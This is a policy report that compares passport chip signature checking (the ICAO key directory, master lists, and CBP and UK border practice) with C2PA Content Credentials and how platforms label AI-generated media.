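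Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice measured how often platforms fail to label AI-generated media. For its first audit, it spent three weeks publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. By October 2025 the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, with 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos from its own built-in generator, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Companies that commented on background did not dispute the findings and said labelling was still in progress.

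The second audit, in March 2026, is the newest independent test of the same five platforms. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them there. IPTC's staff worked out from the results which metadata each platform seemed to read (*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, 2026). "IPTC's field" in the table is Digital Source Type, which records how a picture was made. Meta writes it as unsigned metadata, while Google and OpenAI put the same vocabulary inside a signed manifest.

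| Platform | AI items labelled | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Manifests, but not IPTC's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | IPTC's field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not some images that Meta had marked |
| TikTok | About one third | Not some images that Meta had marked |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | IPTC's field, but apparently not manifests |

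LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed different files. LinkedIn caught everything from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's files, which had no manifest. Pinterest caught OpenAI's and Meta's files but missed Google's, because its software did not interpret the more complex form of manifest that Google uses. If the three generators supplied similar numbers of files, each platform caught two thirds of them. Meta could close LinkedIn's gap by signing its files, and Pinterest could close its own by improving its software.

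The labels on Instagram are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone can edit an unsigned field, as Young and colleagues point out, so a platform that relies on one has no way to check it. This is like a border officer reading a passport's chip without checking the signature.

Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and that Google was attaching credentials more consistently. But both audits probably overstate how well the platforms do, because Indicator posted files it had just made, whereas much of what people see has already passed through other apps, screenshots and reposts. Labelling also varied with the device Indicator used for the upload, which suggests that some signals disappeared before the platform could read them.

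The March audit leaves open whether platforms trace the signer's certificate or merely read the text of the manifest, the question that mattered most at the border. All its files came from genuine generators, so either method would have produced correct labels. Telling them apart would take a file with a signature from an unlisted signer. An audit of labels can also undercount validation. Andy Parsons, who directs content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

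Outside the platforms, viewers have to check media themselves. Browsers do not show Content Credentials by default, but people can install an extension, such as Adobe's for Chrome, or upload a file to a checking site, such as IPTC's Origin Verify. Companies that make AI generators have begun to offer their own checking pages, which laws in California and the EU have required since 2 August 2026 (Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Meta and TikTok introduced detectors in the months around that date, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight (2026). Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools in August. Indicator reported detectors for six of thirteen companies and said that the testers had fooled all but one of them.

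These pages mostly run a narrower check than a border system does. A company's detector can show whether that company's tools made a file, so a viewer with a video of unknown origin may have to try several detectors.

Many people would ask a chatbot whether a video or image is real. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on Sora videos, and The Decoder reported that ChatGPT failed to spot 92 percent of them. Grok called one authentic and attributed it to "Sora News", a news programme that does not exist. Google's Gemini did poorly on Sora videos but recognised all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's own generator, even after the testers removed the visible watermark. Of the three, only Gemini's maker advertised that its chatbot could recognise the company's own images. A chatbot without access to the relevant signal has to guess from appearances,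 and NewsGuard found that the chatbots' answers rarely disclosed this.

Newsrooms have stronger reasons than most viewers to check signed media, and Photo Mechanic and Fotoware, two programs for managing pictures, support the standard or are adding support. The users listed in IPTC's guide include a broadcaster that signs its own programmes, but no newsroom that checks what other people send in. Some newsrooms may well check privately.

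### What viewers see and understand

Most people who come across a signed file see no indication that it is signed. LinkedIn is the main exception. It puts a pin in the top left corner of the image, and clicking the pin shows the tool that made the file and the owner of the signing certificate. YouTube uses the standard to confirm that some videos came from a camera. Its note, "Captured with a camera", appears in the expanded description (PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024)), where the Sora clip's warning also appeared a year later. Viewers who never open descriptions see neither label.

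Research gives some reason to think that labels work once people read them. Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, The Washington Post reported. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, a larger study that IPTC recommends to publishers, examined how 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway understood C2PA's markings and found that the labels increased trust in the platforms.

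More trust is a good result only if people trust the right thing. A credential on a news photograph records who vouches for the picture and how they made it. A reader who mistakes the pin for a sign that the story is accurate will also trust the platform more. The display stage depends on people noticing the small pin while scrolling, and neither finding shows how many do.

Young and colleagues describe general confusion about what these methods are for and what they cannot do. They recommend that public checking tools show only results the software can establish with high confidence, and that C2PA base a common display on user research and test it in the feeds where people see the files. They made these recommendations in January 2026, more than two years after the first signing camera went on sale.

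## How checkers get the keys they need

A checker needs information from outside the passport chip or media file to confirm that the signing key belongs to the party named in the certificate. CBP's inspections lacked this information until 2022.

States share the information needed to check each other's passports through direct exchange, ICAO's Public Key Directory (PKD), master lists and defect lists. For media, C2PA publishes its own trust list. A checker can get that list much more easily than a border agency can collect certificates, but a coalition made up largely of companies decides whose signatures count.

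### Direct exchange between states

The oldest method is bilateral exchange, in which one state gives another its country signing certificate and the second state loads it into its inspection systems. The certificate isn't secret, and a state may publish it on a website, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The receiving state only has to make sure that nobody substituted another certificate on the way. It can do so by comparing the certificate's hash with one that the issuing state printed on paper and sent by diplomatic mail.

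One such exchange is easy, but a border agency needs many. According to *The ICAO PKD*, a presentation by the directory's programme manager (Carolan, 2025), more than 160 states issued e-passports by July 2025, and about 90 percent of passports in circulation had chips. If every pair of states exchanged keys directly, 160 states would need 160 × 159 ÷ 2 = 12,720 arrangements. Each state also replaces its country signing key every three to five years, so a border agency would have to collect and confirm 32 to 53 new certificates a year.

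There are far more document signer certificates than country signing certificates. Besides the three-month limit on each key, ICAO's *ePassport Basics* says that one key should sign at most 100,000 passports. A state that issues five million passports a year would therefore need at least 50 keys a year. Border agencies mostly don't have to collect these certificates separately, because the passport's chip carries the one needed to check it. Every state that answered the Frontex questionnaire said that its passports carried the certificate, and the researchers recommended making this mandatory. Border agencies must still get the country signing certificate from somewhere else.

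In 2010 many European agencies lacked country signing certificates they needed, although twelve states told the researchers that they had exchanged them bilaterally. Seven of the eight respondents who answered a question about other EU states' passports had seen passive authentication fail because the country signing certificate was missing, and two said this usually happened. Three of seven had seen it fail because a signature was wrong. Three of nine had lacked the certificate for their own country's passports. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the check failed more often because the agency lacked a certificate than because something was wrong with the passport.

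The questionnaire also asked how likely various problems were to lead to unauthorised entry. For missing signing certificates, 9 respondents answered very likely, 18 likely and 5 not likely, and the published percentages imply that another 15 gave no rating. Fraudulently issued passports also had a combined 27 answers of likely or very likely, and no problem on the list had more. Copied chips had 18. The ranking is a rough guide to what worried people, because respondents read the question differently. Some had in mind the borders of the day, where few checks were in use, while others imagined a fully equipped border or an automated gate.

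### The Public Key Directory

ICAO set up the PKD in 2007 so that each state could deal with one central database instead of every other state. A new participant first deposits its country signing certificate with ICAO in a "key import ceremony". There were 24 ceremonies in 2025, and participants sent a representative to Montreal for 13 of them (ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026)). The participant can then upload its document signer certificates and its revocation lists, which name the certificates the state has withdrawn. ICAO's system uses the deposited certificate to confirm that each upload comes from that state.

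The directory shares the deposited certificates with other states only in collections called master lists. This matters because border agencies lack these certificates, while the document signer certificates that the directory distributes directly are usually on the chip already. The revocation lists do add information, because a chip cannot record events that happen after the state issues it.

Participation is voluntary, and participants pay an annual fee. The fee has fallen from $43,642 in 2015 to $18,421.85 in 2026, of which $7,209.35 goes to ICAO and the rest to the company that operates the system. Under the current contract, the operator's share drops by $300 for every five additional participants. A state that has joined but not yet connected has 15 months before it owes the operator's share. The fee is small for a government, and connecting the directory to inspection desks and employing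 people who understand certificates probably costs more.

Anyone can download the directory's contents for free, but ICAO gives two reasons for a state to pay. States that don't pay usually have to download by hand, and they still need a way to distribute their own certificates and revocation lists. Distributing these through the directory helps a state's travellers abroad more than its own border guards.

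### Master lists

A master list is a collection of country signing certificates that one authority has gathered, checked and signed. Suppose state A has exchanged certificates with 80 others. It can put all 80 in a list, sign the list with a key certified by its own country signing authority, and upload it to the PKD. State B then needs to confirm only A's certificate by a separate route, and can get the other 80 from the list.

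If A has mistakenly accepted a false certificate, B's checkers will also accept passports signed with the matching key. ICAO's remedy is to compare sources, because a certificate that appears in several master lists, or in a list and a bilateral exchange, is less likely to be false. Comparing them requires B to do some of the work that the list was meant to save.

In March 2020 ICAO began publishing its own master list, which the United Nations signs. According to ICAO (2020), the list was meant particularly for authorities that had struggled to obtain certificates, and states had delivered every certificate on it in person. The first edition held 251 certificates (Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes Master List of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication*). By the end of 2025 the list held 536 certificates from 95 issuers, fewer than 60 percent of the states that issue e-passports.

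Other lists fill some of the gap, but no participant has to publish one, include any particular state or add a new certificate by a certain date. ICAO issues its own list only at intervals. A border agency that relies on lists alone must therefore expect times when a state is already signing with a new key and the agency does not yet have its certificate.

### Defect lists

A passport sometimes fails the check even when the checker has the right certificate, because the issuing state made a technical error, such as the wrong internal identifiers in the Frontex sample. The state can correct its next batch, but it cannot easily recall passports already in use.

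A defect list describes known errors in passports so that inspection systems can allow for them. If an entry records that a certain state's passports from a certain period carry the wrong identifier, the system can ignore that fault in those passports and still check the signature. Without the entry, officers may see so many false alarms that they stop taking them seriously.

The Frontex researchers proposed the idea cautiously in 2011, because somebody has to keep the list current and deliver it to every terminal, and a list of tolerated faults might create a weakness. They added that officers should inspect a document more thoroughly when a defect reduces security. Standards bodies were already discussing a proposal. ICAO calls the result a deviation list, and Carolan's presentation includes "DLs" among the directory's contents.

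Until 2021 the PKD also had a separate branch for certificates that broke ICAO's specifications, so that states could decide whether to import them. ICAO then stopped sorting new uploads on the grounds that the directory is not a regulator. Participants can test their own certificates on a conformance website, but some certificates uploaded since 2021 may contain small deviations. The people who download the certificates now have to spot these themselves.

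### Joining the directory and using it

The PKD began with six participants on 19 March 2007 and had eight by the end of that year, judging by the joining dates that ICAO publishes. It had 45 by May 2014 and 110 by June 2026. Setting the joining dates beside the estimates of how many states issued e-passports shows membership slowly catching up:

| Date | PKD participants | States issuing e-passports | Participants as a share of issuers |
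|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 16 | Over 50 | At most 32% |
| Start of 2018 | 60 | Over 120 | At most 50% |
| July 2025 | 104 | Over 160 | At most 65% |

The shares are slightly too high because a few participants are not states. In March 2026, ICAO announced that the directory included 107 of its 193 member states, but that total also counted the United Nations, the European Union, a southern African regional body, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda. Without them, the total is 101. Nine EU members, including Denmark, Poland and Portugal, were not on the list.

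Membership is weak evidence that a state verifies passports. The United States joined on 2 November 2007, more than fourteen years before CBP began full verification. One possible reason is that each state takes part through a single body of its own choosing. If that body is the passport office, nothing obliges it to connect the border police.

Nigeria shows the same gap from the issuing side. It joined in April 2009, but its immigration service announced only in 2026 that it had completed its integration, after some Nigerian passport holders had authentication problems (Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport*). The integration had started in 2024, and Nigeria had taken a seat on the directory's governing board a few months before the announcement.

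Border systems can verify Nigerian passports only where the border agency downloads the data and uses it, although the immigration service said that systems in every member state could now do so seamlessly. Argentina, supported by 16 other Latin American and Caribbean states, told ICAO's Assembly that some countries do not regularly download certificates and revocation lists (ICAO, *Propuesta de oportunidades de mejora en la implementación*, 2025). It blamed a lack of infrastructure and specialist knowledge, and proposed training, regional sharing and a service that inspection systems could query in real time. The Assembly referred the training and regional sharing proposals for further study. In a working paper for its Facilitation Panel, ICAO (2026) acknowledged that newer participants tended to have quite limited experience of issuing and verifying electronic documents.

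The same Assembly passed a resolution calling on states to join the directory, upload their data and use it in border control. ICAO launched a new version of the system on 27 March 2026, when the Singapore company Netrust took over from the German state printer Bundesdruckerei, which had run the system for ten years (Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026)). The new version has screens designed for non-experts, dashboards that track uploads and downloads, and room for the data needed to verify the whole chain. ICAO also planned a paid programme from September for companies, including those that verify passports by phone.

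In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, ICAO (2026) was still urging existing participants to "redouble their efforts" to make full use of the directory. ICAO's own standard already makes electronic authentication mandatory, but its facilitation annex has a weaker rule that states checking e-passports "should" join the PKD and use its data. If ICAO published figures from the new dashboards, outsiders could see which states never download anything, though a download would not prove that an officer's system ever used the data.

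### Who gets onto the media trust list

C2PA publishes its trust list openly, so a checker can fetch it without paying a fee, going through an embassy or attending a key ceremony. The hard part is deciding beforehand which certificate authorities belong on the list and which products they may certify.

C2PA began with an interim trust list, which determined whose certificates its public checking site, Verify, accepted. It stopped adding to or updating this list on 1 January 2026 (C2PA). The replacement, the C2PA Trust List, is part of a conformance programme with a published certificate policy.

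To get a signing certificate under the new arrangement, the maker of a camera, editing program or AI generator submits the product for evaluation. If the product passes, C2PA adds it to a public list of conforming products, and a certificate authority on the Trust List may issue the certificate. The authority may first ask for live evidence, such as proof from the device's hardware. Each certificate has a field for the product's assurance level, which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed. Passport certificates have no equivalent field, so a border agency that trusts two states' certificates cannot tell from them which state guards its keys or examines its applicants more carefully.

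An assurance level describes how secure the product is, not whether the manifest is true. It helps viewers only if checking software shows it or acts on it.

Since the change of lists, one program can trust a photograph's signer while another reports the signer as unknown, and both can be working correctly. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a checker may continue to accept the interim list but does not have to, and interfaces should clearly distinguish the older kind of trust from the newer. Differences between lists may also explain why IPTC's Metawatch project said that 13 signers were on its trust list while its software graded their manifests only Valid.

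Kaye and Dixon (2025), of the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, object to the arrangement itself in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. C2PA says it does not judge whether content is trustworthy, but they argue that it has built a trust model in which certified authorities decide which signals count as valid or fully trusted. They add that a lack of C2PA metadata can itself count against a file. They did not review the conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, so they did not test whether the published policy has made these decisions fairer.

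The programme answers part of the objection. C2PA charges no licence fee, does not require membership, and has published its rules, so a company that fails can see which requirement it missed. C2PA describes the process as transparent and unbiased. But the same coalition writes the standard, sets the conditions for certificate authorities and oversees the evaluation, and its steering committee includes Meta and TikTok, which compete with other applicants. The public list shows only the products that passed, so outsiders cannot tell from it who failed or who never applied because of the certificate authorities' prices.

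Some gatekeeping is unavoidable, because a list open to everyone would include forgers. ICAO largely avoids the dispute over who gets listed because states do not need its permission to issue passports. *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Hornek, 2026) points out that the passport system has no single root. Each border agency chooses which states' certificates to load. A media checker could also draw up its own list, but most will probably use the one supplied with their software, which gives C2PA's choices much more weight than ICAO's.

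### An Andorran passport and an unlisted camera

By February 2023, CBP had told Senator Ron Wyden's office that Andorra's were the only Visa Waiver e-passports it could not verify. If an Andorran visitor had reached a US inspection desk that month, the hashes would have matched and the signature would have fit the certificate on the chip, which named Andorra, but CBP could not have traced that certificate to the Andorran state. A forger's made-up certificate would have produced the same result. For the officer's purposes, the passport would have had no working chip, and ICAO advises states to treat such a passport much like a non-electronic one.

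CBP did not explain why it could not verify Andorran passports. Andorra was not in the PKD, but that alone cannot be the reason, since CBP could verify passports from Denmark and Portugal, which were not in it either. CBP must have received those two countries' certificates directly or from a master list. A single delivery of Andorra's certificates, confirmed by a separate route, would have let CBP verify Andorran passports too.

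Suppose a small camera company adds Content Credentials to its latest model. It uses free software, runs its own certificate authority and has not entered the conformance programme. A photographer sends a newspaper an original file from the camera. The newspaper's software confirms that the image matches its hard binding and that the signature matches the certificate, but the certificate leads to an authority that is not on the Trust List, so the manifest is Valid but not Trusted. Anybody could set up another authority under the company's name, sign a fake picture and get the same grade.

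Both signatures are correct, but neither checker can rely on the one it has. Nobody disputes that Andorra may issue Andorran passports, so the United States needs only the right file. The camera company, by contrast, has to submit its product, pay a certificate authority and persuade C2PA's evaluators, and the newspaper cannot do any of this for it. The newspaper could ask the company for its certificate and trust that directly, much as states began by exchanging certificates bilaterally. This might suit a newspaper with a few regular suppliers, but it would be impractical for a platform that receives files from everywhere.

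### How keys and signatures age

A collection of keys goes out of date even if nothing goes wrong. If a border agency gathered every country signing certificate in January 2026 and then stopped, nearly every passport would still pass for a while. As each state changed keys, its new passports would begin to fail. By January 2031, every state that kept to ICAO's three-to-five-year schedule would have changed keys, and the agency could not verify the passports those states had signed since. Older passports would still pass, so anyone who did not look at the results by date of issue could miss the problem.

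States can ease the switch to a new signing key with a link certificate, in which the old key signs the new one. A checker that trusts the old key can then accept the new one without another diplomatic delivery. In May 2025 the PKD's operator also began warning participants when their country signing certificates or revocation lists were about to expire, and ICAO credits the warnings with more timely uploads.

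Revocation lists go out of date faster. A state must issue one at least every 90 days, even if it has revoked nothing, because border agencies need a recent list to confirm that no key on record has been withdrawn. If a thief copies a document signer key and the state revokes the certificate the day after a border agency's latest download, an agency that downloads every 90 days could accept forgeries made with that key for almost three months. An agency that has stopped downloading could accept them until the certificate expires, about ten years later.

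Revoking a passport signing key makes genuine passports fail along with the forgeries. The state cannot reliably separate them by signing date, because a thief who holds the key can write any date into the data. Media can use trusted time-stamps, which are better for this purpose because a thief who steals a camera maker's key today cannot obtain a time-stamp from last year. If the maker knows when the theft happened, a checker could in principle keep accepting pictures with earlier time-stamps and reject the rest. Without time-stamps, checkers have no independent way to tell customers' older pictures from later fakes once a maker revokes all its certificates, as Nikon did in 2025.

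Time-stamps also matter because a media file never expires. C2PA says that content signed while an interim-list certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older trust model. A checker needs a time-stamp to apply that rule. The time-stamp is itself a signature, so the checker also needs the time-stamp service's key. C2PA has therefore added a separate trust list for time-stamp authorities.

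Algorithms also become less secure over time. In 2011 the Frontex researchers found that some European states were phasing out SHA-1, an older hash function, but others did not seem to be. The US standards institute NIST had already recommended retiring it for signatures. The workshop's experts had not rated the risk highly, but the researchers urged the change on their own judgement, partly because it was cheap. A state only had to change the software that writes its new passports, since inspection systems already had to accept every permitted hash function. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Any ten-year passports that a state issued using SHA-1 in 2011 would have stayed in circulation until 2021.

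The next replacement will be much larger. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a secret signing key from the public one, which for RSA means finding the factors of *n*. Longer keys would delay this, and new "post-quantum" signature methods are designed to prevent it. Hornek, a specialist at ICAO, told a conference in May 2026 that passive authentication was the passport protocol most vulnerable to such an attack and the one where it would do the most damage. Anyone who recovered a country signing key this way could sign certificates and passports for that state without stealing the secret key, because the public key, normally harmless, is in master lists that anyone can download.

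ICAO is still choosing how to make the change. States could run old and new certificate systems separately, link them with hybrid certificates that serve both, or move to the new system alone. Meanwhile they could double key lengths or shorten the life of passports. The earlier states start, the sooner they can retire the old signatures. If they began post-quantum signing in 2032, ten-year passports with the old signatures would remain valid until 2042. Switching to five-year passports in 2027 would bring that date forward to 2037 but double the number of renewals. Until the old passports expired, inspection systems would have to accept both kinds of signature, and forgers would choose the weaker one.

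Passports eventually solve the problem because each one expires and the state signs its replacement with a newer method, but nobody reissues photographs. A time-stamp from 2026 will not protect a picture if a forger can later break the time-stamp's signature method, since the forger could then produce a false time-stamp with the same date. Somebody would have to add a post-quantum time-stamp to the file before that happened. A broadcaster could do this for its whole archive in one operation, but most signed pictures are on phones and laptops, and their owners are unlikely to hear that they need to do it.

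## Why checkers did or did not check

The United States joined ICAO's key directory in 2007, so a lack of access to keys cannot be the whole reason that CBP did not use them until 2022. CBP also needed a reason to check. A checker's incentive is what it gains by making a check, less what the check costs it, given the checks it already makes. For one passport, this is roughly

*f* × *m* × *L* + *D* − *c*,

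where *f* is the share of passports with forged chip data, *m* is the chance that the checker's other checks would miss the forgery, *L* is the loss the checker itself would suffer by accepting it, *D* is the benefit from forgers who stay away because they expect the check, and *c* is the cost of checking one passport. Even a cheap and reliable check can come out negative. If other checks catch nearly every forgery, *m* is close to zero, and if somebody else bears the damage, so is *L*.

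### The reasons CBP gave

In 2010 officials explained to GAO why most lanes still had no chip readers. After the first installations in 2006, DHS moved the job of installing readers from its US-VISIT program to CBP, which set aside no money for it. In 2008 DHS transferred $11.4 million to CBP to equip every primary lane and secondary inspection area. Officials added that reading the chips had taken longer than expected.

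DHS had made the key check a requirement of US-VISIT but never decided which part of the department would run the database of public keys. Running it well would have made other people's inspections more reliable, so an office lost nothing by avoiding the job.

Officials also said that slow chips had made the key check less important. This argument is weaker, because most of the delay comes from reading the chip, which the workstations in equipped lanes already did. Verifying the certificate's signature as well would add only a fraction of a second. Slow reading matters indirectly, because an agency that expects to read few chips will get little use from a key database.

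DHS accepted the audit's recommendations and wrote in May 2010 that CBP would build a validation system. By July 2011, according to GAO's follow-up, CBP officials still thought the system would help but said they could not spare the resources. They could easily have obtained the State Department's certificates but had not, because they had no system to use them in. They had not found a cost-effective way to get certificates from other countries.

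In January 2014 CBP dropped the plan. Officials again cited limited resources and said it was unclear whether the "incremental security benefit" justified the investment, given the biometric and biographic checks that visa holders and Visa Waiver visitors already went through. In terms of the formula, they were arguing that *m* was small.

The strength of that argument depended on the traveller. It was strong for American citizens, because officers could compare their passports with State Department records, and fairly strong for visa holders, who give their fingerprints to a US consulate before they travel. It was weakest for Visa Waiver visitors, who give no fingerprints before travelling. On a first trip under a given name, their fingerprints can show that they are on a watch list or have come before under another name, but cannot expose an invented identity used by someone with no record.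 GAO's account of the decision includes no estimate of either the benefit or the cost.

CBP has since added another check, Simplified Arrival, which compares travellers' faces with photographs. *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the DHS inspector general, describes it as automating manual document checks. HSToday reported that CBP used face matching on 51.1 million arriving air travellers between May 2019 and September 2021 and sent about 23,000 of them to secondary inspection, which is about one in 2,200.

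Face matching is good at catching impostors, but it is a poor substitute for a signature check when the forger has put the traveller's own face on the chip and the government has no earlier photograph to compare it with.

### Queues at British ports

Britain has the fullest public record of border staff turning off chip checks. The Home Secretary ordered an inquiry in November 2011, after learning that staff might have suspended border checks without ministers' approval. Britain's independent border inspector led the inquiry, and his team visited 17 airports and seaports and interviewed 349 staff. *An investigation into border security checks* (Vine, 2012) reports the findings.

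Since June 2007, UK policy had required officers to open the photograph on the chip of every e-passport. At the ten ports that had disabled chip reading most often, Vine counted 14,812 deactivations between January and June 2011, or about eight per port per day. The UK Border Agency had not monitored them and could not say definitely why they had happened. It suggested that officers had turned chip reading off by accident, trainers had disabled it during courses, or equipment had failed. The count does not measure how long chip reading stayed off or how many travellers passed in the meantime.

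Bastow suggested on a London School of Economics blog that staff under pressure may have fallen back on methods they trusted, and that they may have been protecting the role of human judgement during staff cuts. Both explanations fit the circumstances, but nobody recorded the officers' motives, and the agency's more ordinary explanations may account for many of the cases.

Managers at Portsmouth deliberately restricted chip checks. New scanners that could open chips arrived at the car lanes in August 2010, but managers told staff to use the function only for French identity cards and for travellers from outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus three neighbouring states. Staff left the chips in British and other EEA passports unopened until November 2011, when senior managers found out.

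In July 2011 the Home Secretary approved a trial that officially allowed officers, during busy periods, to stop routinely opening the chips in EEA passports and to stop checking some EEA children against the watch list. Ports used these measures 2,081 times between late July and 4 November.

Border managers had asked for the trial because passenger numbers rise every summer and the agency was losing about 600 staff that year. At Heathrow, traffic had grown by 9.1 percent since 2010 while staff numbers had fallen by 8 percent. The Home Secretary's office said ports should use the measures only when queues got "beyond a reasonable length", but nobody defined what that meant. Heathrow's managers at first told staff to use them from 6 to 9 every morning and evening. The inspectors later found staff at Terminal 3 still using them every morning, even when queues were not unreasonably long. In another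 region, managers encouraged ports to use the measures with the phrase "use it or lose it".

Officers usually kept checking adults against the watch list while skipping the chips. This makes sense for the agency because if an officer admits a wanted person, anyone can later find the name on the list and ask what went wrong, but a forged chip that nobody read leaves no such record.

During three months of the trial, officers at Heathrow detected 106 forgeries, up from 96 in the same months of 2010, but refused entry to 21 percent fewer people, according to the agency's figures. Vine thought the trial might have contributed to the fall in refusals, though other causes were possible. The rise in detected forgeries does not show that skipping the chips was harmless, because the count would not include forgeries that only the chip could have revealed.

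Officers can also use their time in other ways. During the trial, Heathrow managers discouraged staff from questioning visa holders. One officer ignored this and questioned a passenger who had a valid visa and showed no signs of nervousness. The passenger had swallowed 93 packages of cocaine. A signature check would not have found the drugs, so a border agency has to consider whether a few extra seconds are better used checking the chip or asking another question.

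After the trial ended, any port that wanted to relax full checks needed the chief executive's personal permission. By the end of January 2012, no port had asked to suspend the watch-list or fingerprint checks on health and safety grounds, which had been the usual justification. Winter is a quiet season, but the new rule also meant that a manager who wanted to skip a check had to make the request under their own name.

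### Officer-hours per arrest

The 2022 system led to 12 arrests from about 3 million passports, or one for every 250,000 validations. Assuming each validation adds five seconds to an inspection, each arrest takes roughly 350 officer-hours, or almost nine weeks for one officer working 40 hours a week.

| Extra time per passport | Officer-hours per arrest |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 69 |
| 5 seconds | 347 |
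| 10 seconds | 694 |

Biometric Update's *2021 a good year for facial recognition at US ports* reports that US border officers made 48 million face comparisons in fiscal 2021, and gives a total of 46 alleged impostors identified. If all 46 were from that year, face matching found about one impostor per million comparisons, a quarter of the arrest rate for signature checks. The comparison is loose because the two checks look for different kinds of fraud, and the face comparisons include people leaving the country.

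The estimate leaves out building the system, maintaining the keys, investigating false alarms in secondary inspection, and the time people spend waiting in the queue. If the older checks would have caught nine out of ten of the same documents, each additional arrest would take about 3,500 officer-hours. But five seconds is probably too high an estimate for the key check alone where officers already read the chip.

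The largest omission is deterrence. Suppose that without the check, 60 people a year would have tried to enter on forged chips, and that 48 of them gave up when they heard about it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. CBP would still report only 12 arrests, but the check would have stopped all 60 for the same officer time, about 70 hours each. Some of the 48 would have tried another way in, such as borrowing a genuine passport from someone who looked like them.

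The number of arrests is therefore a poor way to judge the check. If every forger knew about the check and stayed away, it would produce no arrests, and a manager who looked only at cost per arrest would have good reason to turn it off.

### What made border agencies check

Automated gates depend on the chip far more than officers do. A gate has to read the chip anyway, so verifying the signature adds little time. Pressure to shorten queues can therefore reduce chip reading by officers and increase it at gates. In the summer of 2011, British officers dealt with queues by not opening chips, while their managers dealt with them partly by sending as many travellers as possible through automated gates.

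The law can also make the check compulsory. The Schengen Borders Code governs checks at the external borders of Europe's passport-free area, and amendments adopted in 2017 cover chips. For EU citizens and others with the right of free movement, the Code requires guards to confirm the authenticity and integrity of the chip data "using the complete valid certificate chain", which means tracing the key, the step that CBP left out.

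The code lets guards skip the check if it is technically impossible or, for passports from outside the EU, if valid certificates are unavailable. A separate provision for travellers from outside the EU likewise requires the check "subject to the availability of valid certificates". The certificate exception gives border agencies an incentive to collect few certificates, because they then have less checking to do. Guards still need the exception for states that have not shared their certificates. Requiring agencies to collect every certificate available to them would remove the incentive.

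The code also lets a state check EU citizens against databases selectively when checking everyone would hold up traffic too much. The state must first assess the risks and notify other states. Travellers who aren't checked against the databases still have their documents examined quickly, but guards are required to use technical devices only "where appropriate", so a busy border post has some discretion.

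Guards sometimes skip the check even without using these exceptions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) acknowledges that they do so when traffic peaks or equipment fails, as several recent evaluations of Schengen borders found. They then rely on the passport's physical features, which are easier to manipulate than signed data. So the legal duty to check did not remove the pressure that had led British officers to leave chips unopened in 2011.

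To relieve that pressure, the European Commission proposed letting travellers send the chip's data through an app before they set off. Border agencies could then verify the signature in advance without keeping anyone waiting, and forgers would have more reason to expect the check. According to the proposal, national authorities caught more than 17,000 people with fraudulent documents in 2023, or roughly one for every 35,000 of the 593 million crossings of the external border. That total includes impostors and people with false visas or identity cards, so it is weak evidence of how common forged chips are.

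In the United States, members of Congress pressed CBP to verify passport signatures, but no specific law required it to. Senator Ron Wyden's office says CBP introduced its 2022 system in response to his request. The system did come after the request, and a senator can embarrass an agency and vote on its budget, whereas GAO can only recommend. But CBP missed the senators' deadline by three and a half years, and by then the readers it bought in 2011 and ICAO's 2020 master list had made the check easier. CBP has not said which of these mattered most.

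### Companies that check passports by phone

Some companies have a stronger incentive than a border agency to check the chip. A bank that opens an account for someone with a false passport may lose money to fraud, so *L* is large and falls on the bank. If the customer applies from home, nobody can feel the paper or look at the passport under ultraviolet light. Customers can scan the chip themselves with most recent smartphones, so the check doesn't hold up a queue. The main drawback is that some customers give up halfway through.

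These companies need the same keys as border agencies. In December 2021 the PKD's board agreed to a pilot that lets private companies use its data, partly because the pandemic had increased demand for contactless checks of passports and health certificates. Biometric Update's *ICAO pilots travelers' digital ID verification upgrades with PKD support* reported 14 participating companies, and its later *Airport digital ID pilot projects draw vendor, national players* reported 28. ICAO now counts 50. One of them, the identity-checking company IDnow, says the pilot allows it to read passport chips through a phone's short-range radio and use the data in its commercial products.

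The pilot covers only travel-related uses, such as checking a passenger before a flight. A bank that wants to verify customers' passports has to get certificates elsewhere, for example from states that publish their own. ICAO expects its paid programme for companies to replace the pilot in 2027. That will be a better test of demand, because paying every year is stronger evidence that a company values the check than joining a pilot is.

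### Who gains from checking media

The formula also applies to signed media, though its terms have very different sizes. A platform can check a manifest without making anyone wait, so officer-hours, the largest term at a border, almost disappear. But platforms have to maintain the software, design a label and answer complaints from people who think the label is wrong, and a warning may make a popular video less popular.

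Platforms also gain less from checking. If a fake video persuades someone to send money to a fraudster, the viewer loses the money, and the platform may have earned advertising revenue from the same video. Few files carry a manifest, as IPTC's sample of web images showed. Those that do mostly come from companies that sign their output, while someone who wants to deceive can use a generator that does not sign. A platform that already uses watermarks, classifiers and users' own declarations may expect manifests to add little.

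Browser makers have even less to gain. Browsers check website certificates because doing so is part of setting up a secure connection and an impostor site could steal the user's password. Displaying a signed photograph requires no such check and carries no comparable risk. The picture looks the same whether or not the browser checks the manifest, so browser makers have little reason to do the extra work unless users ask for it.

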